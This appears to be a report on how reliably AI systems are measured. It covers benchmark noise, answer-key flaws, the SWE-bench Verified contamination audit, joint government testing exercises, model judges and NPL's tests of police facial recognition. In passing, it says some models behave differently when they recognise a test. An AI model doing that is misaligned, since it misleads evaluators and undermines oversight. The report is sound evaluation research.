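The uncertainty budget for a 500-question test included an invented figure of 3 points for the wording of the instructions. Several groups have measured such effects by changing something about a test while keeping the AI model the same. Scores changed by anywhere from a fraction of a point to nearly ten points, and a tester can seldom predict the size of the change for a new test without trying it.

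### Repeating and rewording the questions

A test that asks each question only once can miss inconsistent answers. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of getting each question right, independently on each try. It would score about 97% on one try, but it would get only about 86% of the questions right five times in a row (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). If it always failed the same 3% of questions and always got the rest right, both figures would be 97%.

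A hospital that runs a tool once on each of thousands of notes should look at the single-try figure, which is the share of notes with errors. The stricter figure matters more if the hospital hopes to find a type of note that its doctors can stop checking.

Repeated runs can give very similar total scores. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gave several models a test on Scrum, a way of managing software projects, five times with each prompt. The highest and lowest scores from the same model and prompt differed by only 0.2 to 1.6 points, and the models' ranking stayed the same. Individual answers may have varied more, because a model that misses ten questions in one run and ten different ones in the next gets the same score both times.

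*Measured or Real?* (2026) estimated how reliably a single test set-up shows which questions are hard for a model. It gave 15 models 2,365 school science questions under 32 set-ups, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (perfect), the reliability of one set-up was at most 0.65 for every model. Averaging the results over all 32 set-ups raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

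The usual formula for the reliability of an average of k set-ups is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one set-up. By this formula, a tester needs about five set-ups to reach a reliability of 0.9 with a model that starts at 0.65, and 21 with a model that starts at 0.3. Even the study's models with 7 billion parameters did no better than 0.65. Those models are small by current standards, and leading models may give more consistent results. But a developer who runs a test once and then tries to fix whatever the model got wrong is partly responding to noise.

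Rewording a request can also change which model looks best. *AlienBench* (2026) had ten models invent alien creatures and scored how far each creature departed from familiar ones. The scores varied across five rewordings of the request, and the models' ranking stayed only partly the same.

### Faults in the questions and answers

Mistakes in the answer key can also distort a score. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions in many subjects. All 99 were text-only, required several steps of reasoning and had one exact answer. The official answers to 16 were incorrect or made no physical sense. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would therefore score 84%, and a model that scored 95% would have to be reproducing some of the mistakes. The reviewers did not choose the questions at random, so the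 error rate may be different in the rest of the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger audit, this one of a programming benchmark that OpenAI had helped to create. The benchmark's problems come from faults that programmers had reported and repaired in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the report and the code and writes a repair, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 such problems, three engineers to each, and kept the best 500.

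For the audit, published in February 2026, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the hidden tests were too narrow. One test requires a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one description covers a single fault, but the tests also check two others that the original programmer had repaired at the same time.

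OpenAI also found that some of the problems had been in models' training data. It first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of these requires a setting that the description does not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem, over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only that problem's identification number.

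Flawed problems lower scores and prior exposure to the answers raises them, but the two effects do not cancel out. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers might struggle to score above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Knowing in advance what the hidden tests required was one way to get past the 84% limit. The 31 near-impossible problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, and the best score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months. OpenAI did not show that exposure caused the rise, but nobody could safely have attributed it to better programming.

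The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a good model kept failing, because the auditors did not examine the rest of the benchmark. They would therefore mostly have missed tests loose enough to accept a bad repair, since models pass those. OpenAI showed that exposure had happened but did not measure how many points it added. Even so, three engineers had approved each audited problem in 2024, so careful review before release is evidently not enough.

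Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark. Epoch uses only the 484 problems it has validated on its own infrastructure. In February 2026 it significantly upgraded the software that connects the model to the code, so its scores from before the upgrade may not be comparable with later ones.

### How benchmark makers check their own work

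Faults like these would matter less if benchmark makers routinely looked for them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues examined how often they do. They searched 46,114 articles from leading conferences up to 2024, filtered them with keywords and a small language model, and had 29 experts answer a fixed list of questions about the remaining 445 benchmarks.

Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions covered concepts that people define differently or cannot define clearly. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their material from datasets chosen because they were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators.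 The exam uses numbers that work out neatly, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle numbers that do not.

Reviewers coded a random 46 of the review's articles twice, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review's percentages are therefore approximate, probably more so for judgements such as whether a definition is contested than for whether an article contains a statistical test. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and everything since 2024. Its eight recommendations include keeping back some questions to detect whether models saw the test in training, and analysing what kinds of mistakes models make.

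### One model in three government laboratories

NAAIMES, an international network of government testing bodies, ran its first joint exercise in late 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore each tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B. The exercise included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

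| Institute | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD2.0 (score out of 100) | Instructions for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, no examples |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

Singapore's first GSM8K result was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. They had set different limits on the length of the model's working, and their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. For a test of this length, the formula for uncertainty from the choice of questions gives a margin of about half a point, which doesn't account for either cause.

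After the correction, the UK's score was still 1.6 points below the US's. Every team used the same benchmark, so the choice of questions cannot explain the gap. It may have arisen because the American and Singaporean teams showed the model the same eight worked examples and the British team did not.

The comparison revealed the fault only because the teams had set up the test differently. If all three had used Singapore's original software and settings, they would probably have agreed on about 90%. The teams also corrected the result after seeing one another's scores. This was reasonable in a pilot, but it means the pilot doesn't show how well they would have agreed if they had worked independently. They discussed registering their methods in advance next time.

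On SQuAD2.0, the scores spread over 9.4 points because the teams deliberately wrote different instructions, not because anyone made a mistake. The British score is a fair estimate of how the model performs with plain instructions, and the American score is a fair estimate of how it performs once someone has worked on the prompt. In metrology, these are two different measurands, or quantities being measured, although the teams gave them the same name. The British score is more relevant to a firm whose staff will type their own requests.

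### Models as judges

Many tests have no single right answer, so testers have another model grade the responses. *AlienBench* used three models as judges, and their agreement was close, at 0.913 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though judges can agree and still all be wrong. Four of the ten models under test had a judge from the same family on the panel. Removing that judge did not change any of their ranks, which eases the common worry that judges favour models from their own family.

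*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second NAAIMES exercise, which compared an AI judge with human annotators. Members gave two models potentially harmful requests in ten languages. A third model and the annotators then judged whether each response was acceptable. The model and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%).

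Most often, the model under test gave a warning and then provided the harmful information anyway, and the judge accepted the response because of the warning. For example, one request was about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The response mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would need, and the judge passed it although the annotator did not.

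Such errors are mostly in the same direction, so adding more requests would not average them out. Some of the disagreement may come from the human annotators, though, because most languages had few of them and they sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. Vij and colleagues also took their results from a single run in each language, after a few repeated runs in English and Japanese had looked consistent.

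Judges did worse with agents, perhaps because they had to follow a whole series of actions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports that in the third exercise, one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin both were stricter than people. In one case, a judge noted that an agent had started on a harmful task but still classified the outcome as an outright refusal.

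NAAIMES's best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises testers to check an automated judge against people on a representative sample. It also mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses such a sample to correct the judge's score. Suppose a judge passes 60% of 1,000 responses. People and the judge then both grade another 200, and the judge's pass rate is 8 percentage points higher than people's. The simplest correction subtracts those 8 points from the 60%, giving 52%.

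The judge's usefulness then depends on how often its grades differ from human ones. If they differ on 15% of responses, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 3.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human grades alone. If they differ on 30%, the standard error rises to 4.1 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the judge. At the disagreement rates in the agent exercise, adding 1,000 automatic grades to 200 human ones would therefore help little, and sometimes not at all.

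### Tests of agents

In the cybersecurity part of the same exercise, the British, European and Australian institutes gave two models hacking puzzles from two benchmarks. The models made ten attempts at each puzzle, and the institutes then changed one setting at a time.

Most changes mattered less than the testers had expected. Changing the instructions made no significant difference, and neither did removing one of the agent's tools, because the agents usually found a way to work without it. Doubling one model's limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) brought almost no extra successes. The model had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but it had mostly been repeating itself. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one model's performance but had little effect on the other's.

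However, a single attempt was a poor guide. On the easier benchmark, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 puzzles, and the other model did so for 39. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Problems in the test environment also caused some failures. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another puzzle, the agents needed a file from the internet that their virtual machine could not reach, though a person could open it in a browser. Both models failed that puzzle all ten times.

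A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The search only detects error messages, which may not have caused the failures. The testers thought a more capable model could have solved these puzzles another way. Still, the model that met more of these errors also scored lower on the easier benchmark, so the virtual machine may have caused part of the gap between the two. The exercise covered only two models and had wide margins of error, so it could not show whether this was the case.

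### The 2026 guide and the questions it leaves open

The NAAIMES guide is for third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks, and much of its advice resembles the lessons of the pilot. It recommends that evaluators always score every model in the same way, but whether they should also give every model the same prompt depends on what they want to know. They should keep full logs and record which company was running the model, because the same model can give materially different results when different companies run it. They should also repeat each question, even with the temperature set to zero, because answers can still vary with how a provider batches requests.

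The guide recommends that anyone who adjusts prompts to get the best from a model should do so on separate questions from those used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustment and 20–30% for the score. This prevents testers from fitting the prompt to the test, but it makes the score less precise. A 500-question benchmark would leave about 125 questions for the score, which doubles the standard error from 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points for a system that gets 85% right. The guide allows a different split when there are plenty of questions.

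The guide's recommended method for detecting a badly configured model could weaken independent testing. Evaluators check that early results broadly match the developer's scores or other published ones, and investigate any large discrepancy. This would have caught an error like Singapore's, but evaluators who look for mistakes only when their results disagree with the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. Checking a sample of the matching results as well would reduce the problem.

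The guide leaves out tests of agents, which it says raise further questions about the agent's reliability, the software around the model and the isolated environment the agent works in. Much of its advice still applies to agents, but it does not cover problems like the faulty file names and unreachable downloads in the cybersecurity exercise. It also does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough and what evaluators with little money should do first.

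*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says the network will next work on further guidance, with particular attention to agents. In February, UK AISI had reported a consensus in the network that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but no settled method for doing so. Buyers probably need such a method most, since they use whole systems. Singapore's institute has since published advice on testing whole systems, including realistic test environments and measures of how a system reaches its result.

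### What better measurement can fix

A competent team with enough time and money could deal with many of these faults by repeating runs, varying the wording, correcting the answer key and comparing judges with people, then including any remaining error in the uncertainty budget. But some errors are hard to see from inside a single laboratory, because a score like 89.9% is believable on its own.

A metrology institute could supply a reference set that works like test weights, such as a few thousand stored model responses with agreed grades. A laboratory would run its scoring software and its judge on the set before grading anything else. This would reveal faults in extracting or grading answers, and the set would not become useless as soon as a new generation of models came out. The set would not reveal a limit that cuts off a model's working too early, because the stored responses would already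 be complete.

The problem of models seeing test questions in training can only be partly fixed. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade, though it acknowledges that these take a lot of resources. *Measuring what Matters* points out that even without a leak, developers who keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark gradually fit their methods to it. Somebody therefore has to keep paying for new questions. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so their results may not reflect how they behave in ordinary use.

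People have to choose the criteria for a good response, because measurement cannot determine what they should be. Annotators in the agent exercise disagreed about whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* reports that reviewers of the second exercise found room for interpretation even within one language, despite detailed instructions. Agreeing on criteria in advance makes the grades more consistent.

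The right grade for a response can depend on the country. In the second exercise, Canadian annotators graded the Cantonese responses. One request was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The annotators considered it an invalid test of misuse because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. In the UK, where copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, the poem is protected until the end of 2035.

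## NPL's tests of police facial recognition

NPL's longest public record of testing systems in use is in facial recognition. This is one of the easier kinds of AI to measure, because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, while people can disagree about whether an AI's answer was harmful. Four of its reports, published between 2023 and 2026, cover four products that British police use or may use. All four reports rely on the same collection of faces.

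### How a search works

In a retrospective search, a police officer tries to identify an unknown person from a picture, perhaps taken by a doorbell camera. The software finds the face, extracts its features and compares them with every photograph in a database, usually of people the police have arrested. It scores how alike the faces are in each comparison and gives the officer a list of the closest matches. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a video camera with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts officers to a possible match within seconds.

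The match threshold is the lowest score that the software will report as a possible match. Without one, a retrospective search always returns somebody, even if the person in the picture has never been arrested. Raising the threshold removes wrong suggestions but also some correct ones, for example where a reflection in someone's glasses has lowered the score. Each product has its own scale, so a threshold of 0.8 on one can't be compared directly with a threshold of 55 on another.

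NPL measures two rates at each threshold. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person. If 1,000 of these searches find the right person 990 times, the rate is 99%. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a match. If 1,000 of these searches return a match 27 times, the rate is 2.7%.

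Testers cannot calculate either rate from police records, because officers run a search when they don't know who the person is. Testers need volunteers whose identities they know, and must search for each volunteer with and without that person's photograph in the database.

### The Police National Database study

The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody. Forces run around 25,000 facial searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). NPL tested the software behind these searches, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID. The Home Office commissioned NPL's report on the tests, *Facial Recognition Technologies*, and published it in December 2025.

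The 401 volunteers were actors, extras and teenage police cadets. In the summer of 2022, NPL had taken custody-style photographs of them, photographed them with ordinary cameras and phones, and asked them to take selfies. The Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 custody photographs to make up a large database, with about 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. NPL ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own photograph in the database and 3,914 without it.

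With no threshold, the software put the right person at the top of the list in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It put the right person second in two others and could not process the last picture. The differences between groups appeared once NPL applied a threshold and counted false positives:

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
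|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At the test's rates for a threshold of 0.80, if police ran 10,000 searches for people in each ethnic group, none of whom were in the database, they would get false matches in 4 searches for white people, 400 for Asian people and 550 for Black people. If they ran 10,000 searches each for Black men and Black women, they would get false matches in 40 searches for the men and 990 for the women.

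The figure for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so its 95% range is about 480 to 1,500 per 10,000 searches. The figure for white people probably reflects a single false match, since 0.04% of their roughly 1,800 searches is less than one. NPL's overall standard error, 0.5 points, is about twice what the simple formula gives for 3,914 independent searches, because NPL ran several searches for each volunteer. Grouped questions in a benchmark have the same effect. Even so, the gaps between white people and the other two groups, and between Black women and Black men, are very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

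The size of the disparity depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.80, the false positive rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women, a ratio that newspapers reported. At 0.70, it was only about five times as high (71.6% against 14.9%), but the gap had grown from about 10 percentage points to 57. Despite the smaller ratio, the false positive rate was higher for every group at 0.70 than at 0.80.

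A strict threshold creates a different disparity. At 0.90 the software produced no false positives, but it found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. NPL regards a false match as the more serious error for the people in these photographs, though a victim of crime might give more weight to a missed match.

In a retrospective search, a false match mainly affects the person in the database, whom police may then treat as a suspect. NPL therefore also counted how often each group appeared at the top of the list when the match was false. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women accounted for 37% of these false matches and white men 4%. When NPL reweighted the searches to resemble police arrests, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. NPL concluded that the choice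 of people to search for can matter more than bias in the software. But Black women made up only about 1% of the arrests and white men 69%, so Black women were still overrepresented among the false matches.

Real searches are also harder than the test. NPL's photographers retook blurred pictures, and volunteers' test and database photographs were taken at most a day or two apart. Police compare stills from security cameras and dashcams with custody photographs that may be years old. NPL left out the trained operator and the investigating officer who are supposed to check every match, so the rates describe only the software's suggestions.

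The software was also old. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached 5.9 by the time of the report, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The company says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias. NPL was right to test the version in use, but some of the disparity may have come from slow updating rather than the limits of such software.

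### Live tests and the watchlist

NPL originally gathered its volunteers for a test of live facial recognition. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) examined NEC's NeoFace software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Tony Mansfield, an NPL scientist, and colleagues had the volunteers walk past police cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. After each walk, staff scanned a barcode on the volunteer's badge to record who had passed and when. The team later replayed the video through the software, using a watchlist of about 178,000 images. It ignored matches for passers-by because it could not check whether those matches were correct.

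NPL reused the video three years later for *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Both tests had about 4,000 walks:

| Software | Threshold | Right person found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% |
| NEC | 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% |
| NEC | 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% |
| Corsight | 63 | 83% | 0.00% |
| Corsight | 55 | 89% | 0.17% |
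| Corsight | 45 | 94% | 1.20% |

When Mansfield's team set NEC's software to try to match less clear faces, its true positive rate at a threshold of 0.60 rose to 89%, the same as Corsight's at a threshold of 55. NEC's software then produced 12 false alerts and Corsight's produced 7, too small a difference to show that either is better.

Real watchlists are much shorter than the one in the tests, so they contain fewer people to confuse with a passer-by. When the false positive rate is low, it is roughly proportional to the length of the list. NEC's rate of 0.30% with 178,000 images would therefore fall to about 0.017% with 10,000, or 1 in 6,000. An estimated 38,000 people walked towards the cameras on the busiest day of filming, so police could have expected about six false alerts that day, or about 25 with the threshold at 0.56.

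These estimates assume that the shorter list has a similar mix of people. Mansfield also estimated rates at 0.56 for two imaginary watchlists, one of 10,000 images with the same demographic mix as arrests in London and the other of 1,000 images with the same mix as arrests in South Wales. On the London list, the rate was about 1 in 920 for Black women and 1 in 5,800 for white men. On the Welsh list, it was below 1 in 100,000 for Black women and about 1 in 32,000 for white men. The order probably reversed because people mostly get false matches with others of the same ethnicity and sex, and white men make up a larger share of arrests in South Wales than in London.

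This also affects how to read the Cognitec figures. If the Police National Database resembles the arrests in NPL's report, it holds roughly 190,000 images of Black women and 13 million of white men. A Black woman would then have about six times as many possible lookalikes as in the test, and a white man more than 400 times as many. False positive rates at a given threshold would be higher for everyone, and the gap between groups could be quite different. The table is good evidence that the software performs differently across groups, but it is a poor guide to how often real searches go wrong because NPL did not estimate rates for the full database.

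### When is a system equitable?

In the 2023 study, NPL called a system equitable if results did not differ between groups, or if the differences were not statistically significant or made no practical difference. NEC's software was equitable at match thresholds of 0.60 and above. At 0.56 it was not always equitable, since 22 of the 33 volunteers with a false alert were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the walks.

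The condition about statistical significance is the weak one, because a smaller test is less likely to find a significant difference and so is easier to pass. At a face-match threshold of 0.60, seven volunteers had false alerts, and none of them was white. White volunteers made 45% of the walks, so if false alerts were unrelated to ethnicity, the chance that none of the seven would be white is about 1.5% (0.55⁷). This is a rough check made after seeing the results, and NPL's own test, which compares average rates, found no significant imbalance. But seven people are too few to establish that the software treats groups equally.

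NEC's software recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and everyone else on 90%. The difference between these true positive rates had a p-value of 0.051, meaning that a gap at least this large would have a 5.1% chance of occurring if there were no real difference. This was just above the 0.05 cut-off, so the result counted as equitable.

Some differences in recognition rates had more to do with conditions on the street than with people's faces. The software was worse at recognising people under 21, but most of them were cadets who came on the most crowded day. On that day it recognised volunteers shorter than 170 cm on 77% of walks and taller ones on 91%. Other people probably blocked the camera's view of the shorter volunteers, so moving the camera might help more than changing the algorithm.

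By 2026, NPL had added a practical limit based on national police guidance, which suggests that false alerts should affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in most live deployments. NPL checked whether Corsight's software met this limit for the worst-affected group. At a threshold of 50, the estimated false alert rate for Black women was about 1 in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000 images and 1 in 3,700 with one of 1,800. NPL therefore judged the software equitable at that threshold with the shorter watchlist but not the longer one.

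At 55, NPL judged it equitable with either list because differences between groups were not significant. Black women's estimated rate with the longer list was about 1 in 1,200, which meets the guidance. However, the standard error was as large as the estimate, so the true rate could easily be worse than 1 in 1,000. A stricter rule would require the tester to show that every group is probably within the limit, which would probably take more than 60 Black women.

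NPL's results can still help police choose a setting if police get them in time. Ten London trials between 2016 and 2019 used a threshold of 0.55, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023). Those trials used older software, so their threshold may not be quite equivalent to 0.55 in the software NPL tested. Mansfield later told MPs that he believed police had not run the tested system at the lower settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

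### What police and government did with the findings

Police leaders knew about the bias in the national database's software more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, drew on internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. Police chiefs received NPL's findings in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

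Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces took this as evidence of lost leads, but the fall is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the matches were correct. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of correct matches by only about seven percentage points. The much larger fall in police use suggests that many of the lost matches were wrong, that the poor pictures police use score far lower than NPL's good ones, or both. Finding out would require following up a sample of searches and recording which matches proved correct.

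The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold police were using. The Home Office summary put the true positive rate at the police's setting at "over 99%", which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. In NPL's table, the rate reaches 99% only in that range, where false positives start at 2.7% and rise steeply as the threshold falls. The Home Office left the false positive rate out of its summary and said that the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances".

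The data protection regulator, the ICO, also found out late. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the regulator had learned of the bias only the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. She called this disappointing and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

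The Home Office and police leaders relied on human checks as the main safeguard. They reissued training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the system. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, the inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators had not known that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers had relied on matches too heavily. Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

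*Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells such software, gives figures from the same inspection. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. If the 74% is comparable with the earlier 56% and 14%, police have probably not gone back to the stricter setting.

The Home Office had meanwhile bought a replacement from the company Idemia, which NPL tested on the same photographs in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The highest score for a wrong match was 3,051 and the lowest for a correct one was 3,981, so any threshold between them separated the two completely. Outside that range, differences between groups reappeared. At a threshold with 5% false positives overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although the differences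 by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant.

The gap between 3,051 and 3,981 may not hold in real use. A database with a hundred times as many faces will contain closer lookalikes, which will raise the highest wrong score, and blurred pictures will lower some of the correct scores. In a *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office claimed only that some settings showed no significant variation between groups, and said it would monitor the system in use. By November 2026, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), it was calling the algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", which one test on good photographs cannot establish.

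The replacement is also late. When the Home Office published NPL's findings, it planned to test the new algorithm in early 2026 and told reporters it expected the system to be in operation that year. It now says forces can begin to roll out the system from 2027, so they are presumably still using the Cognitec software. The Home Office also plans to require independent testing of police technology for bias by age, gender and race. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposed an oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body could insist on seeing test results when police do, which would prevent a repeat of the ICO's experience.

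### Accurate but not necessarily useful

Rail police in London spent £320,000 on a live facial recognition trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that the trial produced one false match and did not directly lead to any arrests. One false match in half a million faces is an excellent result. NPL's estimate of 1 in 60,000, for NEC's software at its default threshold with a 1,000-image watchlist, would imply about eight.

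The lack of arrests could mean that no wanted people walked past, that the software missed them, or that police recognised somebody but had no reason to make an arrest. At a true positive rate of 89%, ten wanted people would have produced about nine alerts, so probably few or none passed the cameras. The trial figures alone are not enough to confirm this, because a very strict threshold would also produce few alerts. Police could have sent volunteers past the cameras, as NPL did, to check that the system was still recognising people.

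Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the Home Office. Accuracy may have been similar in the two places. The value of the cameras depends on how many wanted people pass them and whether officers are there to stop those people, neither of which is a property of the software. The Home Office also reported that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but a before-and-after comparison of one area is not enough to tell how much of that fall, if any, the cameras caused.

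### Why NPL could measure this

NPL knew who every volunteer was, so it could check the results without relying on anyone's opinion. The quantity being measured was also easy to define. Once NPL had fixed the software version, the threshold and the database, each search was either right or wrong, and an international standard for testing biometric systems already covered how to count and report the errors.

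NPL could reuse the collection of faces because the volunteers had agreed to further tests and the Metropolitan Police kept the data. This let NPL compare products on the same task years apart. The same test will not work indefinitely, because it cannot detect any improvement on a perfect score like Idemia's. NPL suggested in 2023 that testers could degrade the images, which would be a cheap way to make the test harder and closer to police work.

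NPL could use the same photographs to test the human checks that police rely on. It could show trained officers lists of possible matches, some with the right person and some without, and count how often they chose the wrong face. This would give a false positive rate for the officer and the software together, which is closer to what matters to somebody in the database.

Many other AI systems lack such an answer key. For a tool that reads chest X-rays, a hospital can often establish the truth later from scans, biopsies or the patient's progress, but this is slow and some patients never return. For a tool that summarises medical notes, doctors may reasonably disagree about what belongs in the summary. A recruitment tool is harder to check because the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done. It can see how well the people it hired turned out, but it cannot count the good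 candidates the tool rejected.

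## What firms, assurance providers and experts say they lack

Before NPL's call, several other UK efforts had tried to find out which AI tests people need and what stops them from getting them. These included a government market study, a set of roundtables, an expert meeting and a survey of financial firms. Many of the answers agree, but the respondents were rarely a fair sample of everyone who uses AI.

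### The market study of 2024

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) combined work by three firms. Frontier Economics estimated the size of the AI assurance market. DG Cities surveyed 1,347 business leaders online across seven industries, and interviewed 30 senior leaders in self-driving vehicles, financial services and recruitment. Thinks Strategy and Consulting ran focus groups with 35 members of the public. DSIT did not explain how the firms chose their participants.

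The estimate of 524 assurance firms and £1.01 billion in value added comes from this study. The 524 are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 33 firms that use AI and do assurance in house, and 84 specialists, which contributed £0.36 billion. Independent checkers are therefore a minority of the market. DSIT compared the 84 specialists with the 17 that a government study had found in 2023 and concluded that this part of the market had grown significantly. Some of the increase may come from a more thorough count.

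DSIT found that demand for assurance was weak, mainly because buyers knew little about AI's risks or how assurance could address them. Only 44% of the business leaders felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulations. Nearly all the leaders were familiar with risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), which firms also use outside AI. Far fewer knew of model cards (37%), which are short documents describing how a model was built and tested, or red teaming (35%), in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These figures are self-reported, and a leader who recognises the term "performance testing" may not know how to test a chatbot.

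DSIT found two main obstacles to supplying AI assurance. The UK had no quality infrastructure (standards and accreditation) to show whether an assurance product worked, and assurance firms had too little access to AI models and to information about how developers built them. Developers have that access, which DSIT thought might explain why they were the largest group of suppliers. But focus group participants said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer.

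Some interviewees had trouble defining a measurand. One developer of self-driving vehicles asked, "what does 'safe' actually mean?" and complained that no single term covered everything the industry needed to include.

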